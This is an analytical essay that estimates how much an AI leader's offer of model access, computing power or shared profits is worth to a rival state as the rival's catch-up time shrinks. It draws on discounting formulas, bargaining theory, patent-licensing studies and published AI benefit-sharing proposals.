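# How the value of an offered AI benefit shrinks as a rival's catch-up time falls

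## What an offer of AI benefits is meant to buy

A country or company that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) can offer a rival the use of its models or computers, or a share of its profits, if the rival agrees to accept inspections or slow its own programme. Several researchers and the head of one AI company have proposed such deals since 2024. How much the leader can get in return depends on what the rival would have without the deal, and a rival close behind would soon have much the same benefits anyway.

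Suppose the leading country offers a rival its best model, on the condition that the rival lets foreign inspectors into its data centres for as long as the agreement lasts. The rival's own engineers expect to have an equally good model in seven months. If they are right, the offer gives the rival a model of that quality only seven months early, and it is hard to judge how much inspection the rival should accept in return.

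The offer gives the rival use of the model seven months earlier than it would otherwise have it. The model may be worth an enormous sum to the rival's economy, but the rival will get nearly all of that sum without the offer, from the eighth month on. If accepting the inspections would be worse for the rival than waiting seven months, its government should decline, however good the model is. The inspections would also continue after the seven months, when the rival would have had a comparable model anyway.

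### The terms

An *inducement* is a benefit that one party offers another on condition that the other does something it would not otherwise do. The rewards that helped lead some states to give up nuclear weapons are a familiar example. *Compellence* means getting another party to act by threatening harm if it does not. The two become harder to tell apart when the leader first cuts a rival off from something, such as advanced chips, and then offers to restore it.

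The *concession* is what the rival gives in return. Accepting inspections leaves the rival free to keep building its own model, but slowing its programme delays that model. A rival that slows down and then loses the promised benefit therefore ends up worse off than if it had never signed.

The *fall-back* is what the rival gets if there is no deal, including whatever it can later build, copy or buy elsewhere, so it can be better than what the rival has today. In the invented case, the rival would go seven months without the model and then have an equal one for good, which is much better than never having one.

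*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two measures of time in a model of a leading AI power and a rival that follows it. The *lag* is how long ago the leader had the capability that the rival has today. The *catch-up time* is how long the rival will need, starting today, to reach the offered capability without the deal. The two would be equal if the rival retraced the leader's steps at the leader's pace, but there is no reason to expect that. In the model, the rival progresses partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader. If the leader halts, diffusion fades as the gap closes, because less is left to copy. This lengthens the catch-up time relative to the lag, while growth in the rival's computing power shortens it.

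Gan defines catch-up time as the time a rival needs to reach the level of a leader that has stopped advancing. An offer of one particular model also sets a fixed target, but the leader will usually keep advancing after making the offer. The rival then always has something new to copy, so under Gan's equations it reaches the target sooner than it would if the leader had stopped. Any estimate of waiting time based on a measured gap between American and Chinese models has to correct for this.

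### The claim, strong and weak

The strong form of the claim is that an offer is worth only the delay it saves the rival. The rival compares having the benefit now with having it at the end of the catch-up time. The difference is the *delay value*, and it is the most the rival should give up in return for the offer. The delay value falls towards zero as the catch-up time does.

If that is right, an offer of the leader's systems is worth least to the states whose restraint matters most, because those states are close to building dangerous systems themselves. A country with no AI industry might accept a good deal of regulation in exchange for access to a leading model, but it has little AI development to restrain.

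The strong form of the claim, that every kind of offer loses value as a rival's catch-up time falls, is false. Catching up in AI does not give a rival cash or a defence guarantee, so the value of these does not shrink with the gap. The claim is plausible only when the benefit is a capability that the rival will soon have anyway.

The weak form is that delay sets most of the value of such an offer, and other considerations only adjust it. The rival may not trust its engineers' forecast of seven months, or may fear what the leader could do in that time. Accepting the offer might save it the cost of building its own model. It may also suspect that the leader will withdraw the benefit once the rival depends on it. And an offer can cover each new generation of the leader's systems (*continuing access*), in which case catching up with today's model does not end its value. The weak form fails if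 these considerations regularly outweigh the delay, which depends on how large they are and can't be settled by definition.

### Who has proposed such offers, and for what

The most direct treatment is Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024), which examines what the US government could get in return for sharing the gains from AI. Earlier writing had mostly treated such sharing as a matter of welfare and equality. Justen calls this approach strategic benefit-sharing. The US could use it to draw other states into a coalition on safe AI development, and to secure its lead so that an American project has time to slow down for safety work. A competitor might receive narrow AI models that help defence more than attack, in exchange for credibly committing to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal the weights of American models (the learned numbers that make a model work). Allies in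 the supply chain, such as Taiwan, might receive money and protection in exchange for critical inputs and tighter export controls.

Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing, such as monitored access to a model, which leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which strengthens the recipient significantly. Power-sharing includes providing model weights, offensive military technology or a veto over the use of the most advanced systems. Justen admits that the line is fuzzy, since a large enough irrevocable payment also confers power. The distinction matters most when the United States wants a state to give up its own advanced AI programme. Ordinary benefits may then be too little, because a state such as China could fear that the United States would break the agreement, keep control of the technology and give it nothing in return.

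Justen's case for power-sharing rests on the size of the sacrifice and the problem of trust. Catch-up time supports the same conclusion for a different reason. A close rival can soon build its own substitute for monitored access to the leader's model, but it can't give itself a veto over the leader's decisions. If this is even roughly right, then as the lead shrinks, the benefits the leader can share without losing power will be worth less and less to the rival, which will ask for power instead.

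The value of an offer depends on who receives it. Justen suggests that the United States could protect its lead by sharing models one to three generations behind its best, and notes that these might still be better than anything consumers could otherwise get. But a state with strong laboratories of its own may already have a model as good as the one on offer, in which case the offer saves it no delay. Justen also warns that states might speed up their AI programmes to gain bargaining power if they expect the United States to compensate them for slowing down. A faster programme shortens the catch-up time, which makes the American offer less valuable and increases what the United States must add to it.

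The plan of O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, is addressed to a wider group. Its model is "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower set out a programme for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Members would make three commitments:

- to regulate their own frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) against catastrophic risks;
- to share the benefits of safe systems, especially with states that would otherwise miss out;
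- to keep non-members from undercutting the first two commitments, among other things through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

Here the benefits compensate states for the burden of regulation and non-proliferation. They could be cheaper access to models, reserved computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe wants them to be generous enough to attract members, but structured so that a state that leaves the agreement cannot keep the chips and model weights. The scheme relies on the power to exclude, because a state that breaks the rules then risks losing its supply of frontier hardware and software.

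O'Keefe comes close to discussing the fall-back in two places. Chips for Peace may have to compete with Chinese technological aid that carries fewer conditions, which is a fall-back for the poorer states it hopes to attract. China is also trying to build a chip industry that does not depend on the United States and its allies. O'Keefe writes that if China succeeds, the scheme would be seriously weakened unless its members let China in. This applies the claim's logic to hardware, since the offer of chips loses its influence once the other side can make them, but O'Keefe gives no date for when that might happen.

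A stricter variant, the "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would bar states from importing advanced chips unless an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Access to those chips is a key incentive for joining, which is very strong for a state that has no other supplier but weak for one with its own supply.

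Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed the most ambitious bargain. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined a coalition of democracies that would secure a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by denying chips to its adversaries. The coalition would use its military superiority as a threat and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would do best to stop competing, so as "to receive all the benefits and not fight a superior foe". It is unclear how much Amodei expects the offer to matter compared with the threat. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, describes a version for Beijing in which China would receive AI-enhanced civilian goods and services if it ended its aggression towards Taiwan and other neighbours. Corr thinks this is possible if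 the democracies secure a monopoly over the most powerful AI. China could not catch up under such a monopoly, so this condition excludes the case of a close rival.

By January 2026 Amodei was less hopeful about persuasion. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that authoritarian countries would keep developing AI if the democracies stopped or slowed, and saw no way to convince them to stop. The essay proposes denying them chips and chip-making equipment, which would give the democracies time to build AI more carefully. A note adds that this can work for a few years at most, because those countries will eventually build their own chips. That puts a rough limit on the wait, but Amodei uses it to argue for denial, not to estimate what an offer is worth. Denial also lengthens the rival's catch-up time, which raises the value of any later offer of access. If denial stops working after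 a few years, that extra bargaining power is lost.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* revived the offer in June 2026. It describes a coalition that would share chips and benefits among its members and withhold chips from adversaries. The coalition would begin with democracies and gradually admit less aligned countries that were prepared to meet its standards in exchange for the benefits of membership. The essay also compares a nation three years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. If that is anywhere near right, each month of a rival's delay is worth a great deal, and the leader could have something valuable to offer even if the rival would soon catch up. But the comparison is about military power, the part of its advantage that a leader would be most reluctant to share with a rival.

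*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of motives. It defines benefit sharing as efforts "to support and accelerate" international access to the benefits of AI, so the definition already includes timing. It sorts the motives into three groups. In the first two, economic growth and technological self-determination in poorer countries, states share without asking for anything in return. The third group is geopolitical. States might share benefits to get others to adopt safety standards, or to make losing an AI race less harmful, so that there is less reason to take risks to avoid it. They might also share defensive tools because everyone is safer when more countries have them, which hardly requires a concession in return. Finally, they might share to build partnerships and gain diplomatic support, for instance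 in keeping key technologies from a competitor.

Dennis and colleagues are cautious about offers to competitors. They raise the possibility of restricted and conditional sharing in scenarios where the United States has gained an extremely dominant position, to reassure competing states that their basic interests are safe. The catch-up time in those scenarios is presumably long. Dennis and colleagues also point to models of AI competition in which shared technology narrows the gap, improves the laggard's chance of winning and draws it into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Sharing of that kind shortens the rival's wait for the next system, which reduces the value of the leader's next offer.

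The recipient may see drawbacks that the leader leaves out. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that the strategic approach risks concentrating power further in the United States and China while doing little for the autonomy of other countries. A government that shares this worry will weigh dependence on the leader against the offer, along with whatever concession the agreement names.

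None of these proposals estimates how long a rival would need to catch up, or makes the size of the concession depend on it. Dennis and colleagues come closest when they warn that benefit sharing may be redundant if markets spread the benefits widely and quickly anyway. In a shorter account of the same work, Clare, Manning and Dennis support this warning by citing the hundreds of millions of downloads of openly released models and the falling price of access to advanced ones. They are concerned with users who could soon buy or download a system. The argument also applies to a state that could soon build one, though they do not make that extension.

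Gan does calculate catch-up time, but for a different purpose. In Gan's model, two powers agree to pause, and the catch-up time limits how long the leader has to notice and respond to a secret advance by the follower. A shorter catch-up time means the agreement needs more monitoring, and neither side will accept monitoring whose burden exceeds its gain from cooperating. The model contains no offer of benefits. If one were added, a short catch-up time would weaken the agreement in two ways, because the leader would have to ask for closer inspection when its models are worth least to the rival.

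## Work out what an offer is worth to a rival who would catch up anyway

The value of such an offer to the rival depends on three quantities. The first, b, is the yearly value of the benefit beyond what the rival already gets from its own systems. The second, r, is the rival's *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which it marks down later benefits. The third, T, is its catch-up time in years.

- A benefit of b a year that starts now and never ends is worth b/r today.
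- Without the deal, the rival gets the same benefit T years later. Discounting leaves a fraction e^(−rT) of its value, so this fall-back is worth (b/r)e^(−rT) today.
- The delay value is the difference between the two, (b/r)(1 − e^(−rT)).

Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit b is $100 billion a year and the discount rate r is 10% a year. Having the benefit forever, starting now, is then worth $1,000 billion. If the rival would catch up in seven months anyway, the benefit it would get without the offer is worth $943 billion today, so the offer is worth $57 billion.

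| Catch-up time | Delay value at r = 5% | At r = 10% | At r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 442 | 393 | 316 |
| 1 year | 98 | 95 | 91 |
| 7 months | 57 | 57 | 55 |
| 3 months | 25 | 25 | 24 |

For short waits, the discount rate hardly matters, and the delay value is close to b times T, the undiscounted sum of the benefits during the wait. For seven months, that sum is 58 and the delay value is 57. Benefits after the rival catches up cancel out because the rival would have them with or without the offer. Two governments could therefore agree that the offer is worth 57 even if they disagreed completely about whether the model will still be useful in ten years.

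That cancellation assumes that being early brings no lasting advantage, which is sometimes false. *AMS-OSRAM USA INC. v. RENESAS ELECTRONICS AMERICA, INC* (2025), a US trade-secrets case in the Federal Circuit, concerned the value of a head start. During merger talks in 2004, TAOS, a maker of light sensors, gave confidential designs to Intersil, which used them to develop competing products. TAOS released a sensor containing the secret in early 2005, and Intersil could have worked out the design from it in about a week. The appeals court still upheld a head start of 26 months, the time Intersil would have needed to compete realistically without TAOS's technology. Intersil had to give up about $8.5 million in profits, not counting punitive damages.

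The award was a remedy for wrongdoing, so it is a poor guide to what a willing buyer would pay, but the facts matter for the formula in two ways. First, catch-up time has to be counted until the rival can field an equal product, which may be long after it learns how the product works. Second, Intersil's lead of a few months won a customer whose orders could continue after the lead was gone. The profits in question all came from sales for Apple's iPod Touch, and those sales depended on Apple having approved Intersil's sensor during the head start. If early access to a model would let a rival's companies win customers in the same way, 57 is too low.

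### When the date is uncertain

No government knows its catch-up time exactly. A simple way to model this uncertainty is to assume that the rival has the same chance of succeeding in every month, however long it has already been trying. The arrival time then follows an exponential distribution, and if its mean is m years, the expected delay value is b/(r + 1/m). With a mean of one year, the expected delay value is 91, compared with 95 if the rival is sure to catch up in exactly one year. With a mean of seven months, it is 55, compared with 57 if the rival is sure to take exactly seven months.

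The figure falls because the second year of waiting reduces the benefit's present value by less than the first. A certain wait of two years has a delay value of 181, which is less than twice the 95 for one year. If the rival is equally likely to catch up at once or in two years, the offer is worth either nothing or 181, and the average is again about 91. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) notes that, under standard discounting, a person prefers getting a reward at a random date to getting it for certain on the average date. A rival whose catch-up date is uncertain is therefore slightly better off without the offer than one certain to catch up on the average date, so the offer is worth slightly less to it.

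People do not reliably choose this way. *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with real rewards in which subjects made five choices between random and fixed dates. Only 2.9% always took the riskier option, as the standard rule predicts, and 12.4% always took the safer one. Most were inconsistent, so the experiment gives no simple replacement for the standard rule, and its results may not apply to governments.

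A rival that dislikes risk may value the offer more when its catch-up date is uncertain, because the offer replaces a gamble with a sure thing. How much more depends on its relative risk aversion, the usual measure of how strongly someone dislikes gambles over a given proportion of what they have. At a mean wait of one year, the offer is worth 91 to a risk-neutral rival, whose relative risk aversion is 0. At 1, the dislike of risk exactly cancels the effect of discounting and the offer is worth 95 again, and at 3 it is worth 106. These figures treat the benefit as everything the rival has. A large state for which the model is a small part of national income should be nearly risk-neutral about it, so the offer's value should stay close to 91.

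Getting the mean right matters much more than any of this. Suppose the rival's engineers say seven months and are probably right, but there is a one in ten chance that the project fails badly and takes five years. The offer is then worth about 90 to a risk-neutral rival, compared with 57 based on the engineers' forecast alone. If delays can be long, the most likely date is a bad input to the formula, because the rare long delay accounts for a large part of the offer's value.

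### One model, or every new model

So far we have assumed that the rival gets none of the benefit until it catches up. That assumption suits a capability with a threshold, such as a system that either can or can't run a laboratory unaided. More often the rival already has a weaker model that is steadily improving, so the offered model adds less each month.

Suppose the yearly benefit from the best available model is 100 at the time of the offer and doubles every year, and the rival stays seven months behind the leader. The rival's own models then already bring in 67 a year and will bring in 100 in seven months. Access to the leader's present model, but no later one, gives the rival an extra benefit that starts at 33 a year and falls to zero over those seven months. The total gain is about 10, compared with 57 in the threshold case.

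With continuing access, the gap between the rival's own models and the frontier never closes, because the leader keeps improving. With a lag of L years, the rival's own models always give it 2^(−L) of the benefit at the frontier, so the offer adds the remaining 1 − 2^(−L). That is 33% of each year's frontier benefit at a lag of seven months, and 21% at four. In the example, continuing access would be worth 33 a year at the start, 67 a year after twelve months and 133 a year after twenty-four. Discounted at 10%, it is worth about 45 in the first year and about 276 over three years. The lag is the right measure here because the offer's value depends on how far behind the rival stays.

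Benefits that double every year outgrow any ordinary discount rate, so their total value rises without limit as years of access are added. The offer's worth therefore depends on how many years of access the rival expects to get. The risk of being cut off lowers the value of continuing access much more than that of a single delivery.

Continuing access also loses value as the rival's lag shrinks. If the lag falls from seven months to four, the three-year total falls 38%, from 276 to 171, while the delay value of a single threshold capability falls 42%, from 57 to 33. Continuing access is worth more at any lag above zero, but its value falls almost as fast in percentage terms and reaches zero when the lag does.

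The result is sensitive to the assumption that frontier benefits double every year. If they grew by only 10% a year, continuing access at a lag of seven months would add about 5% of frontier benefits. If they quadrupled every year, it would add 55%. A leader who expects fast progress should therefore think its continuing offers valuable even to a close rival, as long as the rival also expects fast progress. That progress has to increase the benefit to the rival's economy or security, because models could improve quickly on tests while the extra income from each improvement stayed small.

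Shared technology can also narrow the lag, as Dennis and colleagues warned. A rival that studies each new model as it arrives, or uses it to speed up its own research, will be closer behind when the agreement ends than when it began, which is a further gain.

### Model access, computing power and shared profits

The formula applies to all three kinds of offer, but T stands for a different wait in each.

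For model access, T is the time until the rival can get an equal model from any source, and its own laboratories may not be the quickest. If a third country sells a comparable model in three months, or someone publishes one for free download by then, the offer is worth 25 even though the rival's engineers need seven months. So even a small state with no laboratories may have a short catch-up time.

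For computing power, T runs until the rival can make or buy equal chips in the numbers it wants, which can take much longer than the seven months for model access. As in the sensor case, competing with a product can take far longer than learning its design. Amodei thought that denying chips to authoritarian countries could work for a few years at most. If the wait is three years and the chips are worth the same 100 a year, the offer is worth 259, more than four times as much as model access. A rival that makes good chips in small numbers would still gain something from the offer, so the benefit should shrink gradually as its factories expand. If a delivered chip becomes obsolete before the rival can make its own, the benefit ends at that point unless the leader keeps selling.

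An offer of chips also reduces the value of the leader's other offers. In Gan's model, growth in the rival's computing power shortens its catch-up time. If imported chips cut the rival's wait for an equal AI model from seven months to four, the value of model access falls from 57 to 33, so the leader can't simply add the values of the two offers.

Shared profits work differently because a rival that catches up still has to compete for the leader's profits. Suppose the leader makes 1,000 a year and offers a tenth, or 100. If the rival enters the market in seven months and competition wipes out the leader's profits, the payments are worth 57, the same as model access. If half the profits survive, the rival keeps getting 50 a year from then on, and the payments are worth 528. Their value depends far more on how much of the leader's profit survives than on when the rival enters the market.

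Some of the leader's profits may survive the rival's arrival, because some customers may refuse to buy from the rival or be forbidden to by their governments. But competition among the leader's own companies could remove the profits before the rival arrives, leaving little to share. If the rival's concession is to slow down, so that it enters the market after three years instead of seven months, payments that would end on its arrival rise in value from 57 to 259. However, the rival also gives up the profits it would have made by competing, which are part of the concession's cost.

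### Why the leader may get less than the delay value

The delay value is the most a rival would give up for the offer. A rival that gives up 57 to gain 57 is no better off, so it has good reason to hold out for better terms.

Suppose providing the access costs the leader 7, and the rival pays in cash or in something else that both sides value equally. Any payment between 7 and 57 leaves both sides better off, with a total gain of 50 to divide.

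John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) gives the standard answer to how they should divide it. Nash considered two rational parties with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences. The solution had to meet three conditions. No other available deal can be one that both would prefer. If the parties' positions are symmetrical, they must do equally well. Removing deals they would not have chosen must not change the result. The only rule that meets all three is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over having no deal. When they can pay each other in money, this gives both the same profit, so here each gains 25 and the rival pays 32.

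The gains from a deal should be measured from what the rival would have without one, which is 943, including the value of the model it will soon build. A leader that looks only at what the rival has today would start from zero and see a total gain of 993. Splitting that equally would mean a payment of about 500, which the rival should reject because it would do better without a deal.

Unlike cash, inspections and limits can be worth much more to the leader than they cost the rival. Suppose inspections cost the rival 20 and are worth 200 to the leader. Accepting them in exchange for the model would leave the rival 37 better off. But the two sides' total gain is now 230, and an equal split would give the rival 115, so it could reasonably ask for another 78 on top of the model. A rival may therefore turn down an offer that more than covers its costs because it knows how badly the leader wants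 the concession. The delay value limits what the leader can get for the model alone, but the leader may well be willing to offer more.

#### Patience and the shrinking gain

Nash's solution leaves out the haggling. The economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled it in 1982 as a series of alternating offers. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys this approach. One side proposes a division, and the other accepts or makes a counter-offer one period later. Both sides lose by waiting, so a gain one period later is worth only a fraction d of the same gain now.

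If both sides are equally patient, each values a share received next round at d times the same share today. When the proposer can expect a share x, the other side can refuse and get x by proposing next round, and that share is worth dx today. The proposer therefore has to offer dx and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − dx, which gives x = 1/(1 + d). When offers follow each other quickly, d is close to 1 and each side gets about half. The two sides agree at once because both can foresee what refusing would lead to.

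The more patient side does better. When offers follow each other rapidly, the two sides' shares of the gain are inversely proportional to their discount rates. A rival that discounts at 10%, facing a leader that discounts at 20%, would get two-thirds of the gain of 50 and pay about 24.

This result changes when a rival is about to catch up, because both sides then have a much stronger reason to hurry. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares bargainers who settle because they are impatient with those who settle because the talks might break down. As either pressure becomes very small, the outcome approaches Nash's solution. The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues combines both pressures in a model where an outside event has a constant chance of ending the talks in each period. Each side's bargaining power is 1 divided by the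 sum of the event's yearly rate and that side's own discount rate.

The rival's own success is an event of this kind, since it ends any talks about access to the same capability. With a mean catch-up time of seven months, its yearly rate is about 1.7. The difference between discount rates of 10% and 20% matters little next to a rate that high, so the more patient rival gets 51% of the gain instead of two-thirds. The same bargaining formula values the rival's position without a deal at 945. This matches the result from the delay-value formula, which was 1,000 minus the 55 found earlier for an uncertain wait of seven months.

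Slow talks leave both parties with less to gain. If the two sides negotiate for three of the seven months, the delay value falls to 33, and the gain left to divide falls from 50 to about 26.

#### Does the rival have to leave the talks?

Bargaining theory also distinguishes what a party gets while the talks continue from what it can get only by abandoning them. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, explains the difference with the sale of a house. The owner would sell for £50,000 or more, and a buyer would pay up to £70,000. If they are equally patient, they settle on £60,000. If another buyer has made the owner a fixed offer of £59,000, the price stays at £60,000, because the owner would get less by accepting that offer. A fixed offer of £63,000 would raise the price to only about £63,000, since the first buyer only needs to match it.

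The owner can enjoy living in the house during the talks without ending them. This makes waiting easier, so it raises the price even when living there is worth much less than a sale. Muthoo calls living in the house an inside option, and the rival buyer's bid an outside option.

How much of the delay value the leader can get from a rival close to catching up depends on whether the rival can keep developing its own model while it negotiates. If it can, catching up is part of its position during the disagreement, so the two sides divide the 50 that the deal adds and the rival pays 32. If it has to abandon the talks to build its own model, the fall-back is an outside option, which the leader only has to match. The rival then pays the full 57 and gets 943, the same as it would have had alone.

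Most real cases look more like the first. A state normally keeps its laboratories running while it negotiates, and it can keep talking until its own model works. An exclusive contract with another supplier would be closer to the second. So would talks that the leader held only if the rival first paused its programme, but agreeing to pause would already be a large concession. As a starting point, a leader should probably expect a concession that the rival values at roughly half the delay value, and treat anything near the whole of it as a very good result.

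These predictions can fail if the rules change slightly. Binmore and colleagues note that if a party can walk out straight after the other side refuses its offer, as might happen over the telephone, several outcomes become possible, including some in which an empty threat works. They were also troubled that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had reached very different conclusions about outside options from a similar model. But the prediction that an outside option matters only if someone would take it performed well in *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989).

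A catching-up rival's position also improves during the talks. Cramton and Tracy (1994), in *Wage Bargaining with Time-Varying Threats*, studied disputes in which each side's position changes, for instance because strikers find temporary jobs or the firm hires replacements. In their model, the wage depends largely on how the two sides would fare in a long dispute. If the same holds between states, a leader gains little by opening talks when its rival is weakest, because the rival will bargain based on the AI model it expects to have.

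## Check the rule against patent licences, bargaining experiments and space technology deals

A company that wants to use another company's invention has much the same choice as a rival state offered an AI benefit. It can pay for a licence now, or go without until it has developed its own version. Economists have modelled this choice and measured how long imitation takes, so patent licensing is a good first test of the delay-value rule.

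### What a patent holder can charge

A company should pay no more for a patent licence than it would lose by imitating the invention instead. If it imitated, it would lose the profits from the months before its own version went on sale (the delay value) and pay the development cost, C, that a licence would have saved. The maximum price is therefore (b/r)(1 − e^(−rT)) + C.

In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, the economist Edwin Mansfield described the first attempt to measure imitation cost and time, his 1981 study with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner. The study covered 48 new products from companies in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Imitation cost covered everything from applied research to the start of manufacturing and marketing, including the cost of inventing around any patent. Imitation time ran from the start of the imitator's research to the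 day its product went on sale. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long.

The ratios varied widely between products. For about half of the products, the time ratio was either below 0.40 or above 1.00, and for about half, the cost ratio was either below 0.40 or above 0.90. Products that took relatively long to imitate also tended to be relatively expensive to imitate.

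Suppose the leader in the running example spent ten months and $40 billion developing its model, and the rival starts work on a copy when the model comes out. At the average ratios, the rival needs seven months and $26 billion, so its ceiling is $57 billion plus $26 billion, or $83 billion. The ceiling would be $49 billion if both ratios were 0.40, and $116 billion if the time ratio were 1.00 and the cost ratio 0.90.

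The rival's savings on development are easy to overestimate. A company that takes a licence can close its own project and save the money, but a government that wants its own AI laboratories for security reasons will pay for them whether or not it accepts the offer. C is then close to zero, and the ceiling falls back to 57. Money the rival has already spent doesn't count as a saving either.

These figures suggest that imitation usually takes a large part of the original development time, even when it is legal and the imitator knows that the product works. But we can't tell from them whether seven months is right for an AI model. They cover manufactured products from before 1981, and for 14 of the 48 no imitator had yet appeared, so the researchers relied on the innovating company's estimates.

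Patents delayed imitation less than one might expect. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. If the chance of imitation is the same every year, the mean wait is about 4.4 years, and a benefit of 100 a year has an expected delay value of about 304. Using the patent's legal life, then 17 years in the United States, as the catch-up time would have given 817.

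Companies also estimated how much patents raised the cost of imitating 33 products (Mansfield 1984, in *R&D and Innovation*). The increase was below 20% for 23 of the products, but at least 100% for six. Patents mattered most for drugs, where the median increase was about 30%, compared with about 7% in electronics and machinery. Export controls may likewise be nearly useless for one product and very effective for another, so a leader should estimate how long a control delays the rival in obtaining the particular thing on offer.

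For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original development. In many of these cases, the innovator had know-how from long experience with related products that its patents did not disclose. Other information spread faster. In a survey of 100 American companies published in 1985, Mansfield found that rivals generally learned of a development decision within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. But knowing how a product works is only part of imitating it, as the sensor case showed. If AI is similar, a leak of the leader's training method shortens a rival's catch-up time but doesn't eliminate it, because the rival still needs the computers and experience to use the method.

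### When the holder prefers not to sell

The ceiling shows what a licence is worth to the buyer, but the holder may still do better by refusing. In *On the Licensing of Innovations*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) studied two competing companies, one of which can license an innovation to the other for a fixed fee. They found that companies will not license major innovations, but equally efficient companies will tend to license minor ones.

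Suppose, for example, that a major innovation lets its holder take the whole market and earn 100 a year. If the competitor had it too, competition would reduce their profits to 40 each. The competitor would pay at most 40 for a licence, leaving the holder with 80, so the holder keeps the innovation to itself. With a minor innovation, the holder might earn 50 and the competitor 35 without a licence, and 45 each with one. Before any fee, the licence lowers the holder's profit by 5 and raises the competitor's by 10, so any fee between 5 and 10 leaves both better off.

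If AI leaders reason in the same way, they will readily offer modest improvements but rarely decisive ones. This fits Justen's suggestion to share older models, which are of little use to a close rival.

However, a short catch-up time also makes the leader less reluctant to share. In the example, refusing to license the major innovation earns the holder an extra 20 a year, but only until the competitor has its own version. If that takes seven months, the refusal is worth about 12. As the wait gets shorter, the licence is worth less to the buyer and also costs the seller less, so two companies trading access for money could still make a smaller deal. This is harder in AI because the rival gives a concession such as inspections instead of money, and the burden of that concession doesn't fall just because the benefit has shrunk.

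Easy imitation may also weaken the leader's reasons to innovate. In a later model, Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, found that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult. That would reduce the value of an offer of continuing access, which is worth most when the leader keeps producing much better AI models. But the result may not apply to a government that finances AI for military reasons, because it isn't motivated only by profit.

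### Licensing a rival to stop its research

A patent holder can also gain from a licence because the buyer then has less reason to develop its own technology. Gallini (1984), in *Deterrence by market sharing*, gave this as a strategic reason for licensing. An established company that shares its market loses some sales, but it lowers the risk that a would-be competitor will develop a better technology and overtake it.

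An AI leader that wants a rival to slow down has a similar aim. The advantage of Gallini's mechanism over a treaty is that the competitor doesn't have to promise to stop its research, because the licence makes further research less profitable. This works only if the competitor was doing the research for profit. A state that builds its own models to avoid depending on a foreign power would have the same reason to continue after accepting the offer, and perhaps a stronger one.

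Early licensing saves more than late licensing. In *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*, Gallini and Winter (1985) identified two gains from licensing. It lets a company replace an inefficient production technique with a better one, and it lets the company avoid wasteful research. In the running example, the first gain is the 57 from having the model seven months early and the second is the 26 in development costs. If the two sides take three months to agree and the rival spends evenly on its project in the meantime, only 33 of the first and 15 of the second remain, so the ceiling drops from 83 to 48.

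Gallini and Winter also found that the prospect of licensing encourages research when the two companies' production costs start out similar, and discourages it when they start out far apart. A company that is far behind can take a licence instead of trying to catch up on its own, while two close competitors can each hope to become the one that sells the licence. If states behave in the same way, the expectation of a deal would slow a distant follower but could speed up a close one. Justen similarly warns that states might accelerate their programmes to gain bargaining power.

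The buyer may also use what it learns from one technology to win the race for the next. *A Dynamic Analysis of Licensing* (Choi, 1995) calls this the "boomerang" effect and examines a common remedy, the grant-back clause, which obliges the buyer to share its improvements with the seller. One objection to such clauses is that they reduce the buyer's incentive to do research, but an AI leader that wanted a slower rival would welcome that effect.

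### Bargaining in the laboratory

Licensing models assume that the parties understand what they would each get without a deal and bargain accordingly. Experiments can test this because the experimenter sets those payoffs.

An outside option is an alternative that a party can use only by leaving the talks. If the result of *An Outside Option Experiment* holds more widely, a rival whose only alternative is a weak outside option should get no better terms because of it.

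A rival should get better terms if it keeps a fall-back while it negotiates, such as its own AI programme, even a weak one. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, tested what happens when both sides know what each will receive if they fail to agree. In theory, each extra pound of a party's fall-back raises its share by 50p and lowers the other side's by 50p. Subjects responded only about half as much.

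A later experiment showed when people come closer to the theory. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) made subjects earn their fall-backs by doing a repetitive task. In some pairs, both people then made a single demand simultaneously, and they received only their fall-backs if the demands together exceeded the total. Other pairs could exchange proposals freely until a time limit. In about a quarter of cases, one person's fall-back was worth more than half of the total, so an equal split would have meant a loss for that person.

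With single demands and smaller fall-backs, subjects used their bargaining position far less than the theory predicts. Free exchange of proposals helped, and so did a fall-back of more than half, but subjects used their position about as fully as predicted only when both conditions held. One likely reason is that an equal split is so obvious that people tend to settle on it whenever it gives both sides at least their fall-back. Anbarci and Feltovich cite an earlier experiment by Güth and colleagues in which a proposer chose between demanding 85% and one other fixed share. Proposers demanded 85% much less often when the alternative was exactly 50% than when it was 45% or 55%.

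A close AI rival is in the position where the theory worked best. In the running example, the rival's fall-back of 943 is 95% of the 993 the two sides have to divide, and the rival should pay 32, as before. At a discount rate of 10%, the rival's fall-back exceeds half of the total whenever its catch-up time is less than about seven years. That should include any state with strong laboratories of its own.

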